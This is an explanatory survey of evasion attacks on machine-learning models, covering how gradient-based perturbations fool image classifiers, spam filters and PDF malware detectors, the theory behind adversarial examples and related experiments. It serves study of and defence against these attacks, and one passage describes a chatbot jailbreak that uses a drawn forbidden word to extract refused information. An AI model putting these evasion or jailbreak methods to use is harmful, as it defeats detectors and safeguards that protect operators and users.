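# Evasion attacks on deployed AI models: why small input changes cause large errors, and how common the attacks are

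## What an evasion attack is and what it means to call it the most prevalent

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker does not change the model or its training data. Spammers did this when they wrote "che4p" for "cheap" to get past email filters. Researchers do it when they shift the pixels of a photograph, by amounts too small to see, until an image classifier names the wrong object. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err, usually in a way that would not change a person's judgment of it. The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input.

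Evasion is often called the most prevalent attack on deployed AI models. That claim is harder to check than it seems, partly because spammers and researchers do rather different things that are both called evasion.

### Scores, gradients and the size of a change

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Most classifiers compute a numerical score, then pick the class based on which side of a threshold the score falls on.

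A toy classifier labels grey images of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It computes the score $s = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ from the four brightnesses. A positive score means class A and a negative one class B. An image with brightnesses (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.3, so the classifier assigns it to class A. The images that score zero form the decision boundary, where the answer switches.

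Training relies on a second number, the loss, which measures how wrong the output is for the true class. For an image that belongs to A, a common formula is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$, which gives 0.55 here. During training, a computer adjusts the weights (here +1, −1, +1, −1) to reduce the loss over many examples. An attacker can use the same method in reverse, holding the weights fixed and changing the input to increase the loss.

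The gradient gives the direction in which to change the input. It lists how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. For the toy image the gradient is about (−0.43, +0.43, −0.43, +0.43), so darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the other two raises the loss. Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in these directions produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). The score drops to −0.1, the loss rises to 0.74, and the answer changes to B.

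The size of that change depends on the norm, which is the measure of perturbation size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, here 0.1. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, 0.2. The L0 norm is the number of values changed, 4. The attacker could have reached the same score of −0.1 by darkening only the first pixel by 0.4, which would make the L-infinity and L2 norms both 0.4 and the L0 norm 1. A laboratory test fixes a perturbation budget, usually written epsilon, in one of these norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows the faint change to all four pixels but not the strong change to one, and an L0 budget of 1 does the reverse. None of the three norms directly measures whether a person would notice the change.

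The toy attack also required the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients exactly. This is a strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Attackers without the weights can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

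### The definitions of ENISA and NIST

Smallness is part of the definition in ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency. There the attacker works on the inputs to find "small perturbations leading to large modification of its outputs". ENISA compares the result to an optical illusion, and offers the example of images projected onto a house that make an autonomous car brake suddenly. (A picture on the front of a house is not obviously a small perturbation, though it may fill only a small part of what the car's camera records.)

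ENISA divides the life of a model into ten stages, from data collection to monitoring, and marks the stages at which each threat is likely to occur. Three of its threats matter most here:

| Threat | What the attacker does | Stages that ENISA marks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters inputs to cause wrong outputs | Monitoring only |
| Oracle | Sends crafted inputs and studies the outputs, to learn about the model or its training data | Monitoring only |
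| Poisoning | Alters data or the model to change its behaviour | Eight of ten: all except model testing and model evaluation |

Monitoring is the last of the ten stages, when the model is already in service. Evasion and oracle attacks therefore target only running models, and an oracle attack can help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. But running models also face other kinds of attack. ENISA marks poisoning at the monitoring stage too, along with leaks of data or of the model, and inputs designed to slow the model down until it stops serving users.

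The marks show when a threat can arise, but not how often it does. ENISA based its list on a review of more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and on advice from an expert group. This is a sensible way to find out which threats exist, but it would not show which one is most common.

The NIST definition, from Vassilev and colleagues, is a little looser. It describes an adversarial example as a sample whose class the attacker can change at will, "often with only minimal perturbation". The word "often" leaves room for larger changes. Their real-world cases of evasion include people who wore masks or wigs to get past face recognition, and phishing pages whose makers had cropped or blurred the images. A wig is not a small perturbation in any of the three norms, so it fits ENISA's definition only loosely, though it fits NIST's reasonably well.

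The two bodies also classify related attacks differently. NIST's 2019 draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, had evasion, oracle and poisoning among its keywords, the same three terms that ENISA uses. The 2025 index has no oracle class. It splits attacks that extract information into several kinds, such as model extraction and membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data), and puts them under privacy. It treats sending queries as a capability rather than a class of attack, since black-box evasion uses queries too.

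A more important change is that the 2025 taxonomy separates generative AI from predictive AI, the classifiers and forecasting models that, according to Vassilev and colleagues, still made up most industrial applications. The index lists evasion only under predictive AI. The corresponding entries for generative AI are prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input acts as instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which that text arrives through material such as a web page or document. The categories still overlap, because the taxonomy's discussion of evasion in text includes an attack on chatbots. The attacker draws a forbidden word using typed characters, and the chatbot provides harmful information that it would have refused to give in response to a plain request. Because chatbots are widely used, the way such cases are classified could change the ranking of attacks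 by prevalence.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Early evasion attacks targeted spam filters, and their changes to the input were not especially small. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work in 1988, and then to 2004, when two groups, Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. A linear filter works like the four-pixel classifier. Each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the total determines whether the message is classified as spam. A spammer can leave the sales pitch intact for the recipient and add "good words", which are common in legitimate mail, until the total crosses the boundary.

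*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes how real spammers soon went further by moving their text into attached images, which they sent in massive volume in 2006 and 2007. Filters built to analyse text then had nothing to analyse. Filter designers responded with software that reads text in images and with signatures of known spam pictures. The spammers defeated both by adding random noise to the images. Neither trick required them to compute a gradient. Designers then turned to machine learning on visual features, and image spam later declined, though the paper leaves open whether this was because of the filters or because the images took too many resources to make and send.

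The gradient came in with Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013. Earlier work had dealt with linear classifiers and a limited family of others. Their method applies to any classifier whose score is a smooth enough function of the input. Write $g(x)$ for the score, with positive values meaning "malicious", and $x^0$ for the attacker's original sample. The attacker looks for

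$$x^* = \arg\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ the budget. Starting from $x^0$, the algorithm takes small steps against the gradient of $g$ and pulls the sample back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The aim is to get as far past the boundary as the budget allows. A sample that only just crosses it would fail as soon as the defender moved the threshold slightly.

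Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the method first on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They attacked a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels per image, or about six levels out of 255 per pixel if spread evenly. The classifier labelled an altered "3" as a "7", although the image looked only faintly like a 7.

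The more practical test was on malware in PDF files, with 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The detectors counted how often certain structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF risks breaking the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attack only add keywords. With the detectors set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files, the linear detector almost always missed a malicious file after five to ten additions. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker lacked the trained model and had to train a substitute on just 100 sample files labelled by the detector. Neural networks were harder to evade at first, because their score is almost flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient there gives the attack little guidance. They became much easier to evade once the attack included an extra term that made each file more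 like known harmless ones.

In the PDF test, a "small" change meant one that took the attacker little effort, which the distance between the two files represented. The files didn't need to look alike, because nobody was going to compare them by eye, but the altered file still had to work.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year, working on deep neural networks that classify images, and coined the term "adversarial example". According to Vassilev and colleagues, Szegedy's group looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would change the answer to a chosen wrong class. This method minimized the size of the perturbation, which the PDF attack had only capped. Much of the public's idea of evasion comes from this image work, but the field is older. *Wild patterns*, a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli, is subtitled "ten years after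 the rise of adversarial machine learning", which puts the start at about 2008.

### Who calls evasion the most common attack

MinnaLearn's online course *Attacks against machine learning systems* describes evasion attacks as "the most common attacks on machine learning systems", but gives no count or source for the ranking. Similar wording appears in the academic literature.

In an early technical paper, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) offer a framework for testing classifiers and show by experiment that evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks are all feasible. We can infer little from this about how common the attacks are. The paper recounts tricks with images that spammers had already used, but it describes carefully designed attacks on machine learning as something to expect "in the near future". Crude evasion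 was therefore already happening in 2014, while attacks that target the learning method itself were still largely a prediction.

The claim that evasion is the most prevalent attack can mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence. It may mean that evasion of any kind, including wearing a wig or misspelling a word, is the most common attack on deployed models. It may mean that attacks using small, computed changes to the input are the most common. Or it may mean that research papers study evasion more than any other attack.

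Incident records, surveys of organisations and logs from working detectors can all help show how common evasion of any kind is. Whether it ranks first depends heavily on what is counted. If every doctored spam message is one attack, spam alone would probably put evasion first, a true but not very informative result. A count of reported incidents or affected organisations could produce a different order, particularly if prompt injection has its own category. Successful evasion attacks are also the most likely to be missing from the logs, because they look like ordinary harmless inputs to the operator.

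Showing that attackers commonly use small computed perturbations requires stronger evidence, including inputs recovered from real attacks and some analysis of how the attackers made them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one such analysis, of pages that a commercial phishing detector had trouble with, in which the attackers had used simple image edits and no optimisation. Laboratory success rates, however high, cannot substitute for this evidence. Nor can researchers' successes against commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues list several, against malware and email filters, and note that they did not lead to attacks in the wild.

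The claim about research papers is the easiest to settle, because it only requires counting papers by type of attack. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning on one large preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, but that total covers the whole field, so evasion's share would need a separate count. Even a large share would be weak evidence about real attackers, because researchers can choose a topic partly for how easy it is to study. Images are easier to work with because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradient methods can change them directly, whereas an altered program still has to run and an altered sentence still has to make sense.

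## Theory: how many small input changes add up to a large output change

The four-pixel classifier changed its answer when the brightness of every pixel moved by 0.1, which a person might well notice. Much smaller changes can alter the answer of a linear classifier with thousands of inputs, because it adds up thousands of small effects. Their sum is easy to calculate, but researchers disagree about how much of the behaviour of deep networks this adding up explains, and about whether any classifier could avoid the problem.

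### The worst change to a linear score

Write a linear classifier's score as $s = w \cdot x + b$, with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves it by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Because an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$ limits each input separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own, by changing that input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The worst perturbation is therefore $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the score by

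$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If $\epsilon$ is 0.04, or about ten of the 255 grey levels, changing each pixel adds only 0.0004 to the score, but changing all 10,000 adds 4, which raises a score of −2 to +2. Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and that probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

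Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this derivation to argue that even a linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs. If the average weight has size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while the largest change to any one input stays at $\epsilon$. This argument challenged an earlier explanation from Szegedy's group, which had suggested that deep networks are so strongly non-linear that rare pockets of error lie close to almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when $\epsilon$ was 0.25. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

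### Why random noise of the same size does so little

If a coin toss instead determines whether each of the 10,000 pixels goes up or down by 0.04, each pixel still changes the score by 0.0004, but with a random sign, so most of the changes cancel. The average total change is zero. The variances add, so the standard deviation is $0.0004 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.04$.

The chosen perturbation moved the score by 4, 100 times as much as random noise did. Aligned contributions grow in proportion to $n$ and random ones in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio between them is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 when $n$ is 10,000. For noise to typically shift the score by 4, each pixel would have to change by 4, four times the distance from black to white.

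The full factor of $\sqrt{n}$ appears only when all the weights have the same size. In general, the ratio is $\sum_i |w_i|$ divided by the Euclidean length of $w$. If one pixel carried all the weight, the ratio would be 1, and choosing the direction of each pixel's change at random would match the attacker half the time. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, report that earlier work found the same $\sqrt{n}$ factor for both linear and quadratic classifiers. They conclude that purely random inputs are not enough to stress-test an AI system.

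### From linear scores to deep networks

A deep network's score is not linear in its inputs, but any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta .$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ now takes the place of the weights. If each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest change in the output is approximately $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the L2 norm of the input change is limited to $\epsilon$ instead, the largest output change is approximately $\epsilon$ times the gradient's Euclidean length, and the attacker achieves it by moving the input along the gradient.

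Goodfellow and colleagues expected this approximation to hold over useful distances, because engineers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts to make training easier. For example, a common unit called the ReLU passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that makes one step of this kind, as evidence for their view. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports tests on radial basis function networks, whose units respond strongly only near a particular pattern. A shallow one still misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with low confidence. The deeper and more non-linear models they tried were either still vulnerable or hard to train.

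The success of a one-step attack is only indirect evidence of linearity. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is made up of many exactly linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. Lines from test images to their adversarial versions crossed many pieces, usually more than lines of the same length in random directions did. More importantly, the gradient along these lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, so they were more linear near the images, which counts against the idea that too much linearity causes the weakness.

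Sotoudeh and Thakur regard this as a refutation of the linear explanation. It does refute the claim that a network is close to linear all the way from an image to its adversarial version. The adding-up of small effects survives, though, because the total change in the score equals exactly

$$\sum_i \delta_i \, \overline{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}},$$

where the bar means the average slope along the line. The slopes can vary a great deal and the sum can still be large, as long as enough of the average slopes keep the sign that the attacker started with. An attacker can also recompute the gradient after each small step, and then needs the approximation to hold only over that step.

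A Lipschitz constant bounds the output change without the approximation. It is a number $L$ such that, from any starting input, the output changes by at most $L$ times the size of the input change. Bastounis and colleagues derive such a bound for a standard network by multiplying together, across all layers, the most that each layer's weights can stretch a vector and the steepest slope of its units. ReLU units have a slope of at most 1, so ten layers whose weights each stretch a vector by at most 2 give a bound of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. If each layer's weights stretch it by at most 1, the bound is 1. The true sensitivity may be much lower, since the bound assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can.

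A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can still be open to attack. In the 10,000-pixel example, the weight vector has length $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is only 1. The perturbation changes each pixel by 0.04, which gives it an L2 length of $0.04 \times 100 = 4$, and the score moves by 4. If the perturbation is instead measured by the largest change to any pixel, the same classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 100, so whether it counts as stable depends on the norm.

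### When every classifier must have nearby errors

The linear argument takes a given classifier and finds the direction in which it is weakest. Some mathematicians have tried to prove the stronger claim that, for certain problems, every possible classifier has such a direction near almost every input.

Bastounis and colleagues give the example of points drawn at random from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. A point is in class A if its first coordinate is positive and in class B if it is negative. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$. When $n$ is 10,000, a standard inequality shows that the first coordinate is between −0.1 and 0.1 for at least 99% of the points. Almost all points are therefore close to the equator, where the two classes meet. Any accurate classifier must also put its boundary near the equator, so a small change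 is enough to move most points across it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel. Their theorem makes no assumption about how the classifier works. It does assume that the images of a class $c$ follow a probability density that never exceeds some number $U_c$, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. A random image from the class then has a probability of at least

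$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

of being misclassified already or of lying within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image that the classifier puts in another class.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the least a region can grow when every point within a given distance of it is added. The images that the classifier does not assign to $c$ fill at least half of the cube. In high dimensions, extending such a region by a distance that is short compared with the cube's diagonal makes it cover nearly the whole cube, so very little of the cube is left for images of class $c$ that are safe from attack.

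The smallest possible $U_c$ is 1, which means every possible image is equally likely, as in pure static. With $U_c = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives 99.97% for any number of pixels. In an image of 10,000 pixels, an L2 change of 1 spread evenly is 0.01 per pixel. A companion theorem covers attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. With $U_c = 1$, changing about 300 of the 10,000 pixels would be enough for more than 99.9% of images.

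Photographs are very different from static, and the result weakens very quickly as $U_c$ grows. Suppose every pixel in a class stays within one half of its brightness range. The class then fits into a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the cube, so $U_c$ is at least $2^n$. The formula stays below zero, and therefore guarantees nothing, until the budget allows a change of about 0.33 to every pixel. This is a third of the full range, which is too large to count as a faint perturbation. Real classes of images may be far more concentrated than this.

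The theorem also guarantees almost nothing for the L-infinity norm, which the linear example used. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the formula gives about −2.9 even for static, which guarantees nothing. No general guarantee is possible here because a classifier could read a single pixel and split the images at a brightness of 0.5. A change of 0.04 could then flip only the images in which that pixel is already between 0.46 and 0.54.

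Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways a real problem could escape their bounds. For example, a classifier might refuse to label unfamiliar inputs, though an attacker could then push ordinary images into the refused region. They also tested whether the number of pixels matters by itself. They enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged if the allowed change grows in proportion to the length of the image vector. Ordinarily trained networks were easier to fool on the larger images, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to the training. Photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with about the same number of inputs. The team concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, and that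 nobody can know the exact limits for real photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby image that gets a different label as "adversarial", even if the new label is right. On the sphere, a point that crosses the equator really has changed class, so even a perfect classifier would count as "fooled". Because such bounds hold for any classifier, *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) explores how they apply to human vision. If people still label images the same way after faint changes, as they seem to, then natural images cannot satisfy the assumptions that would guarantee adversarial examples for changes that small. This kind of theorem would then not rule out a machine that did equally well.

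*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes bounds that hold for every classifier from those that depend on the classifier already making some errors. Bastounis and colleagues describe a result of the second kind, in which the two classes are spheres, one inside the other. Any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of one sphere is on average vulnerable to perturbations whose size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a model that made no errors would not be vulnerable in this way. The resulting misclassifications would be real errors, because the spheres do not touch and such a small perturbation does not move the point to the other class.

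Other results depend on the network. According to Bastounis and colleagues, one theorem shows that for any fixed network size there are data on which every accurate network of that size is unstable, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable. Other theorems concern networks with random weights, a case they call somewhat artificial. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends this work to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Trained weights are not random, so these results do not apply directly to deployed models. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a gap remains between the rigorous results and practice, but they think the theory gives a plausible high-level explanation.

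### Classifiers that look stable under noise

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not explain why random noise so rarely finds the nearby errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, set out to explain both facts together. Their simplest result concerns a single input at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat decision boundary. If the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input, with $\delta$ at least $\epsilon$, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

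$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values. If the decision boundary is flat, random noise with ten times the radius of the smallest successful attack would cross it at most about once in ten million tries. With fifty times the attack's radius, a factor close to the square root of 3,072, the upper bound on the chance of crossing rises to 27%.

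A second model also describes the data. Two classes occupy balls of radius 1 whose centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, neither class is too concentrated in any one place, and the classifier splits the space halfway between the centres. Suppose both classes are uniform, $n$ is 10,000 and the centres are 0.1 apart. The balls appear to overlap almost completely, but the formulas give an error rate of at most about two in a million. All but about two points in a million lie within 0.1 of the boundary between labels, yet random noise of that radius gives a wrong label at most about three times in 100,000. This happens because, as on the sphere, most of each ball's volume lies in a thin slice around its middle.

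Sutton and colleagues then measured both kinds of sensitivity in trained networks. For each image that a gradient-based attack could fool, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, each no longer than a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length. The table gives their results on images outside the networks' training data. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The first three rows are medians over several two-class problems.

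| Images | Input values | Fooled by a chosen change | Of those, fooled by any noise sample: up to 2 times the length | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50 network) | 150,528 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

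The broad pattern fits the theory. Noise twice as long as a successful attack almost never works, and noise ten times as long works least on the images with by far the most inputs. The numbers fit less well. Under the flat-boundary formula, 2,000 samples of noise at ten times the length should succeed on about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they succeeded on two in five. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues searched for the smallest attack along a single gradient direction. The shortest route to the boundary may have been considerably shorter than the attack they found, which would make the noise more than ten times as long as that route. The boundary may also have been curved.

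Neither model needs a large Lipschitz constant, so limiting a network's overall sensitivity would not be enough to remove the effect. A small gap between typical inputs and the boundary hides the weakness. In a variant where the two classes touch, Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance of random noise changing the label does not vanish as the dimension grows.

The two-ball model has the same limitation as the sphere in explaining errors on photographs. Its classifier is the best one available without further knowledge of the data, and a point that crosses the boundary has often become a more typical member of the other class. But adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat does not make it more like an aeroplane, at least to a person. Sutton and colleagues extend their results to curved boundaries and more general data, but these conclusions depend on where typical images lie relative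 to the boundary, which nobody has established for photographs in general.

### The boundary-tilting objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) say the linear argument leaves out the most important part. The change in the score grows with the number of inputs, but if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values, the score itself grows in proportion, so the ratio between them stays constant.

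They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about fifty times as many pixels. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits required an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the extra pixels barely reduced the change needed in each one.

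The objection shows that the derivation in the 10,000-pixel example depends on the image starting close to the boundary. The image started with a score of −2, although weights of 0.01 on 10,000 pixels can produce scores in the tens, so the contributions of its pixels must have nearly cancelled.

Tanay and Griffin built a toy example in which this argument fails. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, which again gives 10,000 inputs. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If we scale those 5,000 weights to 0.01 and put the boundary midway, black images score −25 and white ones +25. Changing each pixel by 0.04 moves the score by only $5{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.04 = 2$, but reaching the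 boundary requires a change of 25. The attacker would have to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. High dimension and a linear model are therefore not sufficient for small input changes to cause errors.

Tanay's *Adversarial Examples, Explained* uses a two-dimensional case to argue that high dimension isn't necessary either. In a simple version, one class is at (0, 0) and the other is at (1, 0), so the second input is always 0 in the data. The score $x_1 + 10x_2 - 0.5$ separates the classes perfectly, but adding 0.06 to the second input of the point (0, 0) changes its score from −0.5 to +0.1. The large weight on $x_2$ doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary data, because $x_2$ is always 0 there.

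In what Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting, the boundary leans along a direction in which the data hardly vary, so it still separates the classes but passes close to the data. They measure the tilt as the angle between this boundary and that of a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearer average. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the points. If the class averages differ only in the first direction, the distance from each average to the boundary falls to about a sixth of its original value.

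Training can produce such a tilt by overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples. Tanay and Griffin showed this by replacing 5% of the images in their toy case with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every example, the tilt was about 3 degrees and the adversarial examples were very weak. Without it, the model labelled every training image correctly, including the noise, but the tilt was about 87 degrees and barely visible perturbations changed the answer. Both runs used the same number of inputs and the same type of model.

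The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. High dimension probably still matters because it makes memorisation possible. A classifier can memorise random images only if it has enough directions in which to separate them, and photographs vary little in many directions. Once the boundary has tilted, faint changes to many pixels add up linearly and carry an image across it.

Overfitting alone does not explain all of Tanay and Griffin's results, however. When they rescaled the MNIST pixels in two standard ways before training, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2% and 1.5%, but the tilt rose to between 85 and 90 degrees. A classifier can apparently get better on ordinary images while becoming easier to attack. Tanay also accepts that the simple picture does not apply to state-of-the-art deep networks, whose boundaries are too convoluted to draw in one plane. *Bridging Adversarial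 Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a related conjecture about such networks, that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt along directions of low variance. Even if it does, geometry alone cannot show whether those directions held only accidents of the training set or also faint patterns that help to identify the classes.

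## Experiments on what networks learn and why it leaves them sensitive

A faint perturbation might fool a network because of an accident in that network's training, as with the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin produced by overfitting. It might also work by changing a pattern that helps identify the class but that people do not notice. The second cause would be harder to fix, because a network that ignored the pattern would lose useful information.

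Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks do learn such patterns and that attacks exploit them. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an image looks. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the feature averages zero. The feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if

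$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

is also positive, so that it still tends to agree after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation for every image. A useful feature that fails this stricter test is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training treats robust and non-robust features alike, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels.

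### Training on labels that look wrong

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. They then chose a target class for each training image and perturbed the image until the classifier assigned it to that class. They limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, or about two grey levels out of 255 per input value if spread evenly. They stored each altered image under its target label, so a dog perturbed to be classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the new training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

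In one version they drew the target class at random, and in another they chose it by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, got the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
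| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking despite its lower accuracy, because a network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would mislabel nearly every ordinary photograph. The new network was right on 43.7% of them, so the perturbations must have contained information about the target class that also holds for unaltered images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

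A weakness of the random version is that a perturbation towards "cat" might add a faint trace of features that people do use, and the new network might learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that this could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation is less plausible for the fixed-rule version, where the much stronger visible features all point to the wrong answer.

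Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build a training set without the fragile features. They altered unrelated images until these produced the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the original training images did. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a partly robust classifier. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, this classifier kept 42.2% accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a normally trained network. But at 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Their analysis suggests that the new classifier had found fragile features in the filtered data too. What a network learns therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

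Researchers also dispute how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether networks can learn good general representations from these features alone, as they should if the features are as useful as ordinary image features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that the fragile features can do harm even without an attacker, citing unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

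### Adversarial examples that carry no usable signal

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can fool a network without using useful features. The attack searches for a perturbation that makes one network err while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still answer correctly. A perturbation that adds real evidence for "cat" should affect all the networks, so this method favours changes that work only on the target.

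With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a freshly trained network, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard adversarial examples. It had instead learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. Even the network trained on standard examples gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time, more often than the correct one. With L2 attacks, the correct label was slightly more common than the shifted one, so the balance between faint and visible features depends on the attack.

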